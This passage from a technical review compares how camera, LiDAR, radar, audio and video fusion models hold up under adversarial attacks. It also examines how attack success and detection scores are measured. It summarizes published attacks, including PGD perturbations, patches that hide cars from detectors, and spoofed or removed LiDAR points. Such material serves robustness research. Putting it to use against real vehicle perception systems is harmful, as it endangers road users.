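Adding sound helped if the attacker could alter only the video, and hurt if the attacker could alter only the sound. A video-only model ignores sound, so it keeps its clean accuracy in that case. If the attacker could alter both, adding sound more than halved accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds. The small gain on MIT-MUSIC was 4 of 104 test videos, so it could easily be chance.

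Even when adding sound helped, discarding the altered video would have been better. On MIT-MUSIC, a sound-only model scored 59.6 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent for the fused model with altered video. On Kinetics-Sounds, the scores were 36.0 and 26.4 per cent.

FGSM is a weak attack, so these figures probably overstate how much accuracy would remain under a stronger one. When Tian and Xu attacked the fused MIT-MUSIC model with PGD, accuracy fell to 13.5 per cent with the sound altered, 1.9 per cent with the video altered and zero with both.

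Redundancy helps more when data go missing by accident than when an attacker alters them. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) blanked out random parts of Kinetics-Sounds clips. Their model still classified at least half of the clips correctly with up to 20 per cent of the data missing. But FGSM attacks on the video and sound inputs of a closely related model succeeded up to 78.3 per cent of the time.

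### Newer tests

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their tests of five camera-radar models that fusion does not inherently guarantee robustness. But they did not test a camera-only model under the same attacks, so we can't tell whether adding radar made the models more robust. A 2022 comparison found camera-LiDAR fusion more robust than single sensors, so the answer may depend on the sensors and the design.

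*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) includes the matching single-input models but doesn't use physical sensors. Its models predict whether the price of gold in Shanghai will rise or fall the next day from two images of the previous 15 trading days, one a chart of prices and trading volumes and the other a grid of 15 technical indicators. Both images come from the same price series, so someone who falsified the prices would normally change both. Ma presents the attacks as a stress test of the image-based models, not as a realistic threat.

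Ma scores the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the answers are no better than chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. The table gives results for a small network under a PGD attack that can change each pixel by up to 1/255.

| Model | Clean | Chart altered | Indicators altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 0.109 | −0.088 | – | – |
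| Indicators only | 0.079 | – | −0.186 | – |
| Early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 | −0.317 |
| Late fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 | −0.072 |

Late fusion did better than the matching single-image model when the attacker altered only one image. It lost little when the attacker altered the indicators, and its score was still 0.048 when the perturbation budget doubled to 2/255. When the attacker altered both images, late fusion did about as badly as the chart-only model, and early fusion did much worse than either single-image model.

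Ma plotted each model's score at five perturbation budgets from 0 to 1/255. For a larger network, ResNet-18, fusion gave almost no benefit when the indicators were under attack. Changes of 0.25/255, a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, lowered the score to −0.999 for the indicator-only model and −0.959 for late fusion.

These models had little accuracy to lose. A coefficient of 0.12 corresponds to about 56 per cent accuracy if rises and falls are equally common and equally easy to predict. Ma also excluded days when the price moved by less than 0.6 per cent, because the models did little better than chance when those days were included, and this left 279 days for testing. The results are therefore more useful as an example of how to set up the comparison than as evidence about cameras and radars.

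### Was it robustness or just better clean accuracy?

A fused model can be more accurate under attack than a single-sensor model only because it has higher clean accuracy. Suppose a camera-only model has 80 per cent clean accuracy, a fused model has 90 per cent, and an attack succeeds on 40 per cent of the inputs each model initially classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is then 48 per cent for the camera-only model and 54 per cent for the fused one. The extra sensor raised accuracy under attack by six points, but the attack was just as likely to change a correct answer.

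We can split the difference between two models into a part due to clean accuracy and a part due to resistance. Let C be clean accuracy and K the share of initially correct answers that survive the attack, which is 1 − ASR. With F for the fused model and S for the single-sensor model,

C_F·K_F − C_S·K_S = (C_F − C_S) × (K_F + K_S)/2 + (K_F − K_S) × (C_F + C_S)/2.

The part before the plus sign comes from the difference in clean accuracy, and the part after it comes from the difference in resistance.

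With the video altered on Kinetics-Sounds, the fused model of Tian and Xu was about 8 points more accurate than the video-only model. About 2 of these points came from higher clean accuracy and 6 from greater resistance. With both inputs altered, the fused model was about 11 points less accurate. Its higher clean accuracy added about 1 point, but its lower resistance cost 12. (This calculation estimates K from the published accuracies, so it assumes that the attack corrected no mistakes.)

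The split doesn't account for the two models classifying different inputs correctly before the attack, so researchers should also take the inputs that both classified correctly and compare how often each model stays correct under attack.

Sometimes accuracy under attack rises while clean accuracy falls, which makes the gain easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on video, sound and text, added their method to FGSM-EP, an existing defence. Clean accuracy fell from 79.1 to 78.1 per cent, while accuracy under the PGD attack rose from 63.8 to 68.6 per cent, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. They counted an input as robust only if the model classified it correctly both before and after the attack, so mistakes that the attack happened to correct didn't raise the score. But they compared defences only on models that use every modality, so their results don't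 show whether combining modalities helped.

Averaging accuracy over attacks can also favour a model that ignores a sensor. On Kinetics-Sounds, the video-only model averaged 34.5 per cent over attacks on video, sound and both, compared with 23.6 per cent for the fused model, largely because attacks on sound can't affect it. Tian and Xu tried to correct for this by adding clean accuracy to the average, but the video-only model was still 4.6 points ahead. Listing clean accuracy and accuracy under each attack separately, for both the fused and the single-sensor models, makes this effect easy to see.

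## Is early or late fusion more robust?

Wang and colleagues reached different conclusions in two versions of the same paper. In the June 2020 version, *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, they concluded that late fusion was more robust than early fusion. In the version published in 2022, retitled *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, they concluded that early fusion was usually more robust, but that its advantage largely disappeared after adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs).

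### The 2020 version: is there a car in front?

The 2020 models classified each scene by whether a car was close ahead. Wang and colleagues validated them on 132 KITTI scenes. They tested the image patch and the LiDAR shifts separately and together, switched off each sensor in turn, and attacked the image while the LiDAR was off. They calculated the attack success rate only on scenes with a car in front.

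Two results cast doubt on the conclusion. Against the early-fusion model built on VGG, a standard image network, the image attack succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time but the joint attack only 53.0 per cent. This fails the nesting test, so the true joint rate was at least 63.6 per cent and the model was less robust than its joint result suggests.

The other odd result made late fusion look better than it was. With the camera switched off, the late-fusion model predicted "car" for every scene, which gives a perfect attack success rate of zero on a one-class measure. A model using only the LiDAR could usually distinguish an empty road from a blocked one, so either the late-fusion model had learned to make little use of the LiDAR, or it failed when given a blank image. Wang and colleagues reported both odd results themselves.

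The sample was also small. Even if the 63.6 per cent had been calculated from all 132 scenes, its 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 8 points either way.

### The 2022 version: where are the cars?

In the 2022 version, Wang and colleagues switched to object detection. Their models drew boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in scenes from Waymo, another driving dataset. They tested on only the first frame of each validation sequence (202 frames) because frames from the same sequence look alike.

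The researchers built four models from one detector, YOLOv4. The early-fusion model took five values per pixel: red, green, blue, a LiDAR depth, and the distance to the LiDAR point from which that depth was filled in. The late-fusion model had one full network for the image and another for the LiDAR depth and distance maps, and joined their features just before the layers that predict the boxes. The other two models used only the image or only the LiDAR maps. The researchers trained all four from scratch because starting from a network trained on photographs might have made the fused models ignore the LiDAR.

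The measure was mean average precision, which averages the detection score over the three classes. Without an attack, early fusion scored 0.361, late fusion 0.350, the image-only model 0.322 and the LiDAR-only model 0.238.

The attacks used PGD with an L∞ budget to push the predicted boxes away from the true ones. Some could change the whole image or every LiDAR point, and others only the pixels or points inside the cars' boxes. Early fusion was substantially more robust than late fusion to whole-image attacks, but Wang and colleagues describe the difference as nearly negligible for the other three kinds. Early fusion's advantage therefore comes mostly from one threat model, which they consider unrealistic because an attacker on the road can't alter every pixel.

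The near-tie on LiDAR attacks may also be weak evidence about the models' robustness. In a transfer test, LiDAR perturbations built on one model and applied to another were, in the paper's words, "as ineffective as white-box attacks". This suggests that the attack searched poorly for perturbations, so it could have missed a real difference between early and late fusion.

A repeat on 118 KITTI scenes gave mostly the same conclusions. One exception was that early fusion became extremely robust to LiDAR attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this model used the LiDAR even less than the one trained on Waymo. If so, the result gives little reason to prefer early fusion.

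#### Adversarial training and its side effects

Adversarial training made early and late fusion about equally robust, but it often made them worse. Training on whole-image attacks lowered the early-fusion model's clean score on Waymo from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the model less robust to image attacks, except very strong ones, which defeated every model. The same training helped the late-fusion model against whole-image attacks but not against attacks inside the cars' bounding boxes.

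Training on LiDAR attacks lowered clean scores less. They fell to 0.301 for early fusion and 0.295 for late fusion when the attacks covered the whole point cloud, and were 0.338 and 0.331 when the attacks covered only the cars. Both kinds of training made early fusion more robust to attacks on the whole point cloud, but the original models did better than any of the retrained ones against LiDAR attacks confined to the cars.

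Training against attacks on one sensor also tended to make the models less robust to attacks on the other. After training on whole-image attacks, scores under LiDAR attack fell sharply, possibly because the model learned to rely less on the image and more on the LiDAR. But part of the fall reflects the lower clean score. To show that the model became more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks, one would need to compare the share of its clean score that it keeps under attack with and without this training.

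Training on simultaneous attacks on both sensors reduced these problems but raised robustness only slightly. Limiting the training attacks to the cars' boxes almost always gave better results, even against attacks on the whole image or point cloud. Wang and colleagues think that training on unrestricted attacks makes a model too cautious, and they show an example in which such a model drew a huge box around a car. Mean average precision counts such a loose box as an error, but the same box could still have given the right answer to the yes-or-no question in the 2020 version.

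### What changed between the versions

| | 2020 classifiers | 2022 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Is a car close ahead? | Draw boxes around three kinds of object |
| Measure | Attack success rate, scenes with a car only | Mean average precision |
| Test data | 132 KITTI scenes | 202 Waymo scenes, repeated on 118 from KITTI |
| LiDAR data in early fusion | Depth values on the image | Filled-in depth and distance maps |
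| LiDAR data in late fusion | Point cloud | The same two maps |
| Image attack | Patch on the car ahead | Whole image, or all the cars' boxes |
| Joint attack in testing | Yes | No |
| Sensors switched off | Yes | No |

The two versions differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which change reversed the result, but two changes seem more likely than the others. In 2020, the early- and late-fusion models received the LiDAR data in different forms, so the comparison was partly between pixels and point clouds. The 2022 version fixed this and added the whole-image attack, the only attack that clearly favoured early fusion.

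The 2020 and 2022 versions differ less in their results than in their conclusions. For image attacks confined to cars, the 2020 results favoured late fusion and the 2022 results showed almost no difference. Neither version provides strong evidence that early fusion is more robust to stickers on cars.

### Merging sound and video at four points

A cleaner comparison takes one design and changes where it combines the inputs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) did this in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the Lens of Adversary*, with a model that classifies the sounds in ten-second YouTube clips into 527 types. For early fusion, they joined the video features to the spectrogram at the start of the sound network. For late fusion, they combined the final predictions of separate sound and video models. Two other versions joined the inputs in between, before or after the sound network's transformer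 layers, which relate different moments of the clip to each other.

The attack changed only the sound, with an L2 budget of 0.3. The table gives mean average precision over the sound types and includes a model that used sound alone.

| Model | Clean | Attacked | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.39 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Early fusion | 0.41 | 0.07 | 17% |
| Middle fusion, first version | 0.41 | 0.19 | 46% |
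| Middle fusion, second version | 0.44 | 0.21 | 48% |
| Late fusion | 0.44 | 0.27 | 61% |

Models that merged their inputs later kept more of their score under attack. Early fusion did slightly worse under attack than the sound-only model, so adding clean video at that stage didn't help. Every attack altered the same input with the same budget, so the comparison doesn't mix units.

The trend clearly favors late fusion, but only for attacks on the sound, because Li and colleagues left attacks on the video for future work. In their early-fusion model, the video features passed through the attacked sound network, so an attack on the video might have produced a different order of robustness. Their late-fusion model was also the largest, since it needed two complete networks, and its extra parameters may account for some of the difference.

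The attack was weak in one respect. Instead of a separate perturbation for each clip, the researchers computed a single one on the training set and added it to every test clip. There are also signs that the search for it fell short. On the sound-only model, a perturbation restricted to part of the frequency range lowered the score to 0.077, while an unrestricted one with the same budget lowered it only to 0.104. The unrestricted search could have chosen the restricted perturbation. (The researchers fitted the perturbations on one set of clips and scored them on another, so this isn't quite proof of a failed search.)

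The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of fusion. A sound-only ResNet, a convolutional network, fell from 0.352 to 0.214 under an attack with the same budget. It kept 61 per cent of its score, the same share as the late-fusion model, without using any video. Li and colleagues suspect that the ResNet's structure may have obscured the gradients that the attack needed. Anyone who compares an early-fusion model built on one network with a late-fusion model built on another could easily mistake an effect of the network for an effect of fusion.

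### One altered frame among several

Yang and colleagues, whose defence learns which input to leave out, chose late fusion because early fusion had done badly in their preliminary experiments. One experiment tested action recognition on UCF-101, a set of short video clips, using two to five frames from each clip, one of which the attacker altered. The early-fusion model placed the frames side by side in one large image before processing them, while the late-fusion model processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs.

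| Frames | Early, clean | Early, attacked | Late, clean | Late, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% | 16.3% | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 22.5% | 73.5% | 67.0% |

Extra frames hardly improved clean accuracy, but they made late fusion much more robust. Averaging can explain this. Suppose each clean frame gives the right action a lead of 4 points, and an altered frame can give a wrong action a lead of 10. If one of two frames is altered, the wrong action wins by 6 points in total, but if one of four is altered, the right action wins by 2.

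But unlike camera and LiDAR data, frames from one clip come from the same sensor and show nearly the same thing. An attacker who can alter one frame can probably alter all of them.

Averaging also failed to give any protection on the kitchen videos in the same paper's main experiments. Lack of redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because KITTI's three inputs are highly redundant and averaging still left an average precision of only 12.6 when the camera image was altered and about 3 when either depth map was.

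Those experiments also compare joining features with averaging predictions, both of which some papers call late fusion. Averaging merges later but brought no consistent benefit. On the kitchen videos, accuracy fell to zero for both methods, but the right action was among the model's top five guesses about 12 per cent of the time with averaging, compared with 3 to 4 per cent with joining. On film reviews, joining was more accurate, with 56.9 per cent compared with 52.6 when the sound was altered, and 39.5 compared with 35.5 when the text was altered. For cars, the methods were within two points of each other under every attack.

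The supplement has one more comparison, on whether film reviews are positive or negative.

| Altered input | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.9% | 56.9% |
| Video | 18.2% | 51.2% |
| Text | 27.5% | 39.1% |

The gaps are large, but the two models differ in more than the merging point. The early-fusion model is a transformer that processes all three inputs together. The late-fusion figures for sound and video match those of the feature-joining model, which the main paper calls mid-fusion. The table gives no clean accuracy, so readers can't work out the early-fusion model's attack success rate. The task has only two possible answers, so even the late-fusion model was at best slightly better than guessing.

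### Why the merging point might matter

The main argument for late fusion is that it protects the clean sensors' features from the attack. Yang and colleagues point out that early fusion mixes altered and clean data from the first layers on, so the attack affects the features the model extracts from both. In late fusion, the model extracts the clean sensor's features before the altered data can affect them.

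Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each give a value between 0 and 1, called c and l, and both are 0.9 on a clean scene. One model adds the values and outputs "car" if c + l − 1 is above zero. Another multiplies them and outputs "car" if 2 × c × l − 0.5 is above zero. If an attacker lowers c to 0.2, the first model's score is 0.1, so it still outputs "car". The second model's score is −0.14, so it no longer does, because the low camera value also shrinks the LiDAR's contribution.

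However, shielding the clean features doesn't protect the final decision. The damage is limited in this example because c can't go below zero, but real networks often produce scores with no such limit. An altered input can then outweigh intact ones, as it did in the averaging models on the kitchen videos. Shielding also does nothing against an attacker who alters every sensor.

The argument for merging earlier is that the model can compare the sensors' data before detail is lost. Suppose someone paints a life-size car on a flat wall. An early-fusion model can learn that an image region that looks like a car should also have a car's depth profile. A model that merges finished predictions receives only a confident "car" from the camera and "no car" from the LiDAR, with nothing to show which is right. Zhou and colleagues warn that joining camera and radar features after separate encoders may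 lose fine-grained interactions between them.

Yang and colleagues' tests of the detector in their defence provide some evidence for this. The detector identified the altered input in 73 to 89 per cent of attacked kitchen clips when it compared features, but in only 41 to 55 per cent when it compared the scores of finished single-input models. The defended model's accuracy under attack was also lower when the detector used scores. The features evidently contained signs of tampering that the final scores had lost. But they came from separate networks, so the result is evidence for merging before the final predictions, not for merging raw data. The model also had to be trained to detect inconsistencies. Ordinary training on clean data does little to teach a network this, since its sensors almost always agree.

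Theory hasn't settled whether early or late fusion is more robust. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the L2 perturbation needed to change the prediction of a late-fusion model with two inputs. The bound grows with each input's confidence margin, which is its score for the right class minus its score for a competing one. A late-fusion model should therefore be more robust the more confidently each sensor identifies the right class on its own.

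Larger margins improve robustness only if they grow by a larger factor than the scores' sensitivity to the input. Doubling every score in a model, for example, doubles its margins but also doubles how fast the scores change with the input, so the decision boundary and the smallest successful perturbation stay the same. The bound also covers only late fusion, so it can't show that early fusion is worse.

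### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added little direct evidence on physical sensors. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models, including one they class as late fusion, DORN. Its worst rise in depth error under camera attacks was between those of the other two depth models. These results don't allow a comparison, because only one model used late fusion and none used early fusion. Ma compared early and late fusion directly in gold-price models. Late fusion did better when the attacker altered one image, but the models' clean scores were barely above chance.

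The largest recent study, *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite, though it deals with models that combine an image with a written question. It tested 18 such models and sorted them into three groups by how closely they integrate the two inputs. In the least integrated group, a separate image network passes its features to a language model through a narrow connection. In the middle group, the image network and language model were trained together on a large scale, but the image features still enter only once. In the most integrated group, image features re-enter at several layers, or image and text share the same layers from the start.

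The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 or add misleading text to the picture, but did not change the question. The risk in the table is the share of initially correct answers that at least one attack made wrong, averaged over the models in each group. The first column uses three standard attacks, and the second adds two that the researchers designed after studying where the standard ones failed.

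| Integration | Models | Risk, standard attacks | Risk, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 4 | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| Middle | 7 | 71.5% | 88.4% |
| Most | 7 | 50.5% | 75.6% |

More closely integrated models have lower risk in both columns, but the gap between the least and most integrated groups shrinks from 36 points under the standard attacks to 21 under the stronger ones. The standard attacks missed more weaknesses in the closely integrated models and so exaggerated their advantage. Even stronger attacks might shrink the gap further.

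Zhang and colleagues call the trend correlational, because the groups also differ in model family, size and training data. To reduce this problem, they looked at successive models from one family, Qwen. At 7 to 9 billion parameters, the risk fell from 79.5 per cent for a middle-group model to 73.1 and then 59.5 per cent for two models from the most integrated group. The second drop is more than twice the first, even though it is between models in the same group, so something other than the level of integration must be making newer models harder to fool.

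The groups don't correspond exactly to early and late fusion either. None of the models combines finished predictions, and the most integrated group contains two quite different designs.

### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

The best way to start comparing early and late fusion is to move the merging point within one network, as Li and colleagues did. For a camera and a LiDAR, every version would need the LiDAR data in the same form, the same training data and, where the layers match, the same starting weights. Late fusion usually needs two feature extractors, so researchers should also test a slimmer late-fusion model with as many parameters as the early-fusion one. Training each version several times would show whether the designs differ more than repeated runs of the same design do.

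A fair test uses the same budgets and the same amount of computation for every model, but attacks each one with the strongest method that researchers can build for it. An attack that works well on early fusion may stall on late fusion, as the standard attacks did on closely integrated models in *FusionAudit*.

The attacks should cover the camera alone, the LiDAR alone and both together, each over a range of budgets. If shielding holds, late fusion should do best when one sensor is clean, and its advantage should shrink as the attacker gains control of that sensor too. If the two robustness surfaces cross, neither design is more robust in every case, and the choice depends on which sensors an attacker can reach. Testing with each sensor switched off, and comparing against single-sensor models, would show whether a model resists LiDAR attacks only because it makes little use of the LiDAR.

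Such a test also needs more scenes than either version of Wang and colleagues' paper used. If both models face the same scenes, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

n ≈ 7.8 × (share of scenes on which only one model is right) / (difference in accuracy)².

If exactly one of the two models is right on 20 per cent of scenes, detecting a true difference of five percentage points in accuracy would take about 630 independent scenes. Detecting a difference of two points would take about 3,900.

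## How are the measures adapted to object detection and physical attacks?

Most research on fusion in cars tests object detectors instead of classifiers, because a car has to locate other road users as well as detect them. The COMMIT certificates, the 2022 YOLOv4 comparison and part of the camera-radar study by Zhou and colleagues all dealt with detectors.

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The list can be any length, so a detector can miss an object or report one that isn't there. Accuracy under attack is defined for models that give one answer per input, so researchers have adapted it to detectors in several ways, which can give very different results for the same attack.

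### When does a box count as correct?

Researchers compare a predicted box with the true one by their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = volume inside both boxes / volume inside at least one of them.

A detector counts as having found an object if one of its boxes reaches a chosen IoU with the object's true box, commonly 0.7 for cars. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box has the right size but sits half a metre too far forward. Seen from above, the two boxes share 7 square metres and cover 9 in total, so the IoU is 0.78 and the detector has found the car. If the box is instead half a metre too far to the side, the IoU is 0.6 and the detector has missed the car.

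Some scores use only this view from above and ignore height. If the first box also sits 20 centimetres too high on a car 1.5 metres tall, its IoU in three dimensions is 0.61, so it no longer counts. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, simulated objects on car roofs in KITTI scenes. One object lowered the score of PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, by 44 per cent in three dimensions but only 24 per cent from above.

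The IoU threshold can change the attack success rate even more. Suppose a detector finds ten cars almost perfectly before an attack. Afterwards, its best boxes for nine of them have IoUs of 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.72, 0.68, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and the tenth car has no box. The attack counts as hiding six cars at a threshold of 0.7, two at 0.5 and one at 0.3. Five of the six cars counted as hidden at 0.7 still have a box on or near them, and a driving system might well brake for it.

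A threshold of 0.7 can overstate the danger from hidden objects but understate the danger from invented ones. If the attacker fakes a car and the detector reports it slightly out of place, with an IoU of 0.6, the attack counts as a failure, although the attacked vehicle may still brake for the fake car.

### Success rate and average precision can disagree

Average precision (AP) reflects both false detections and missed objects. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. To calculate AP, researchers go through the boxes from most to least confident, work out the precision at each level of recall, and average these values. At each level, they usually take the best precision at that recall or higher. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

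Suppose a detector finds all ten cars in a test set and reports nothing else, so its AP is 1. With a threshold of 0.7, four attacks would change its results as follows.

| Attack | Share of targeted cars hidden | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the one car it targets | 100% | 0.90 |
| Adds ten false boxes, more confident than the real ones | 0% | 0.50 |
| Adds ten false boxes, less confident than the real ones | 0% | 1.00 |
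| Shifts every box to an IoU of 0.6 | 100% | 0 |

The third attack leaves AP unchanged, but a car that acts on every box would react to ten obstacles that don't exist. At a threshold of 0.5, the last attack would not affect either measure.

The same disagreement appears in *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks on LiDAR data from the Waymo dataset. One attack removed the LiDAR points in a 20-degree sector around a target vehicle. LoGoNet, the benchmark's only camera-LiDAR detector, then missed essentially every target, but its mAP fell only from 68.6 to 64.9. The drop was small because each attacked frame has one target among many objects, and at least half the frames are clean by design. False objects hardly affect mAP. In one setting, the LiDAR detector PTT accepted 21 per cent of the fake vehicles while its mAP rose from 74.9 to 75.0.

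Cheng, Zhang and colleagues define attack success rate differently, as the relative fall in mAP. By that definition, the 20-degree attack on LoGoNet has a success rate of about 5 per cent instead of 100.

As with classifiers, the attack success rate depends on which objects are included in the denominator. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises studies that count objects the detector had missed before the attack. It also counts an attack as successful if the detector still identifies the object but with a confidence below 0.15.

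### Early attacks on fusion detectors

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, reported missed objects and false detections separately. They tested MMF, a camera-LiDAR detector, by simulating a coloured object on the roofs of vehicles. For each dataset, they optimised one object to work on every vehicle and made it appear consistently in the image and the point cloud.

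A vehicle counted as missed if the detector had found it before the attack but afterwards produced no box that had an IoU above 0.7 with it. A box counted as invented if its IoU with every real object was below 0.3 and it didn't overlap any box from before the attack. A displaced box with an IoU of 0.5 could therefore cause a miss without counting as invented. The table gives the share of attacks that caused each kind of mistake on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset from North American cities.

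| Object optimised to mislead | KITTI, missed | KITTI, invented | KITTI, either | XENITH, missed | XENITH, invented | XENITH, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random object) | 5.7% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| LiDAR | 8.0% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 15.3% |
| Camera | 26.1% | 3.4% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 10.8% | 49.6% |
| Both | 32.8% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% |

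An object optimised against the LiDAR was little more effective than a random one, so the attacks worked mostly through the camera. But both sensors always captured the object, so these aren't single-sensor attacks in the usual sense.

Tu and colleagues conclude that adding a camera made the detector more vulnerable than using LiDAR alone. That conclusion rests mostly on XENITH, where the attack succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time against a LiDAR-only detector. On KITTI the success rates were close, at 33.2 per cent for the LiDAR-only detector and 34.7 per cent for the fusion detector.

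Measuring the rates separately also showed where a defence fell short. Training on attacked inputs and cleaning up image features cut the rate of missed vehicles on XENITH from 43.2 to 3.6 per cent, but the rate of false detections only from 11.8 to 7.5 per cent. Tu and colleagues think the second drop was smaller because the model sometimes attaches image features to LiDAR points far behind the object.

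Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked only the camera image of AVOD, another camera-LiDAR detector. On KITTI, they hid 94.17 per cent of the vehicles that AVOD had found before the attack, and their attempts to make it detect nonexistent vehicles succeeded 89.1 per cent of the time. A single patch, designed to work on any vehicle, hid 64.03 per cent of them. Patches of random noise hid none, so simply covering part of a car was not enough. But the paper describes no separate set of images for testing the patch, so the 64 per cent may not carry over to new scenes. It also gives no IoU threshold for success.

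The median L2 change per pixel was about 0.28 for hiding an object and over 1.3 for inventing one. Park and colleagues don't state the pixel scale, but it probably runs to 255, because 1.3 would be an enormous change on a scale from 0 to 1. On either scale, inventing a vehicle seems to have taken more than four times as much change.

When images were paired with LiDAR data from different scenes, AVOD still correctly identified 91 per cent of the objects in the LiDAR data. The detector evidently relied mostly on LiDAR, yet an attack on the image alone could hide nearly every vehicle. How much a model uses a sensor on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an attack on that sensor can do.

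Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, extended camera-only attacks to six newer camera-LiDAR detectors and one camera-only detector, using scenes from nuScenes. A patch on the road lowered one fusion detector's mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 and another's from 0.886 to 0.553. The mAP of the other four fusion detectors hardly changed, so the widely quoted fall to 0.353 is the worst case, not a typical result.

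A patch on the target object worked on all six. The average confidence in the target fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while the mAP for other objects stayed at about 0.95, so anyone who looked only at that mAP would have missed the attack. Lower confidence hides an object only if it falls below the system's cutoff for discarding boxes. The average target would still be detected with a cutoff of 0.15, but not with a cutoff of 0.2.

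The camera-only detector's confidence fell by 90 per cent, compared with an average of 79 per cent for the fusion detectors, so the clean LiDAR data seem to have helped a little. In the study's small physical test, the researchers photographed pedestrians with and without a patch and put the photographs into 30 existing frames, keeping the original LiDAR data.

### What newer tests add

*ATLAS* compares nine detectors, including several that combine data from successive frames. Detectors that scored higher on clean data tended to miss fewer targets when the attack removed points, but to classify more fake vehicles as real when it added points. Zhang, Panse and colleagues attribute the second trend to a common training method that pastes copies of objects into scenes, which trains detectors to classify inserted shapes as real.

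The scoring rules may account for part of both trends. The benchmark counts every hidden target, including any that the detector would have missed without an attack, which makes weaker detectors look more vulnerable to removal. A fake vehicle counts only if the detector draws a box around it with an IoU of at least 0.7. A weaker detector that detects the fake but places the box inaccurately would therefore look robust.

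The results for LoGoNet do not show clearly whether fusion improves robustness. PHiM, a LiDAR-only detector, has a clean mAP of 68.7, almost the same as LoGoNet's. When a dense fake vehicle kept pace with the car, LoGoNet accepted 12 per cent of the fakes and PHiM 23 per cent. When the fake stood still beside or ahead of the moving car, LoGoNet accepted 37 per cent and PHiM 33 per cent, even though the attack did not alter LoGoNet's camera images.

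### What takes the place of the norm?

An L2 budget is a poor way to limit an attack that uses a real object, because the attacker has to build, carry or place something instead of changing input values directly. Researchers therefore limit these attacks by quantities such as the area of a patch, the dimensions of an object or the number of false LiDAR points.

Tu and colleagues required every part of their object to lie within 0.8 metres of its centre horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically. They then varied the size limit and plotted the attack success rate against it, producing a robustness curve with metres on the horizontal axis. The success rate rose as the object was allowed to grow. They also plotted recall against the IoU threshold, so readers don't have to rely on results at a threshold of 0.7 alone.

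Cheng, Zhang and colleagues measured their roof objects by volume, area seen from above, surface smoothness and the L2 distance between the surface and its starting shape. None of these was clearly related to attack success when the attacker knew the detector. When they tried the objects on other detectors, only a larger area consistently helped, and only for scores measured from above.

Their tests also show why an ordinary object is a useful baseline. A plain sphere on the roof lowered one detector's 3D score by 21.5 per cent. An earlier attack method started from that sphere and optimised it, but the resulting object lowered the score by only 7.0 per cent.

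For attacks on the laser signal, *ATLAS* sets the budget by the number of added points, from 100 to 1,000, or by the width of the sector where points disappear. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) counts the narrow wedges of the LiDAR's view that the attacker alters. With 20 wedges, its attack succeeded 96.55 per cent of the time on nuScenes, compared with 78.29 and 73.47 per cent for two older methods.

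These budgets don't always behave like a norm. In *ATLAS*, widening the sector from 20 to 60 degrees lowered the attack's success rate on LoGoNet from 100 to 68 per cent, because the simulated device removes a smaller share of the points when it covers a wider area. An attacker whose equipment can cover up to 60 degrees could still choose 20, so the success rate for a budget of "up to 60 degrees" is 100 per cent. The wider attack still reduced mAP more, to 63.6 rather than 64.9, probably because it also affected other nearby objects.

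The threat model should also include physical conditions. *OBJVanish* (2025) tested objects designed to escape LiDAR detection and found that the attack succeeded less often as the number of laser beams rose from 32 to 128. A success rate measured on a sensor with few beams may therefore overstate the risk to a car whose sensor has more.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe their test conditions in unusual detail in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. They used two small boards, totalling about 0.25 square metres, to hide a parked vehicle from a real test car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar. They counted a frame as a success only if none of the three sensors' detectors found the vehicle, which happened in 90 per cent of 351 frames.

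The attack's success depended strongly on distance, which the average does not show. The system detected the vehicle in 24 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, in 5 per cent at 10 to 15 metres and in none beyond 15 metres. If every 5-metre band between 5 and 30 metres had equal weight, the success rate would be 94 per cent, so the average depends on where the car was when it recorded the frames.

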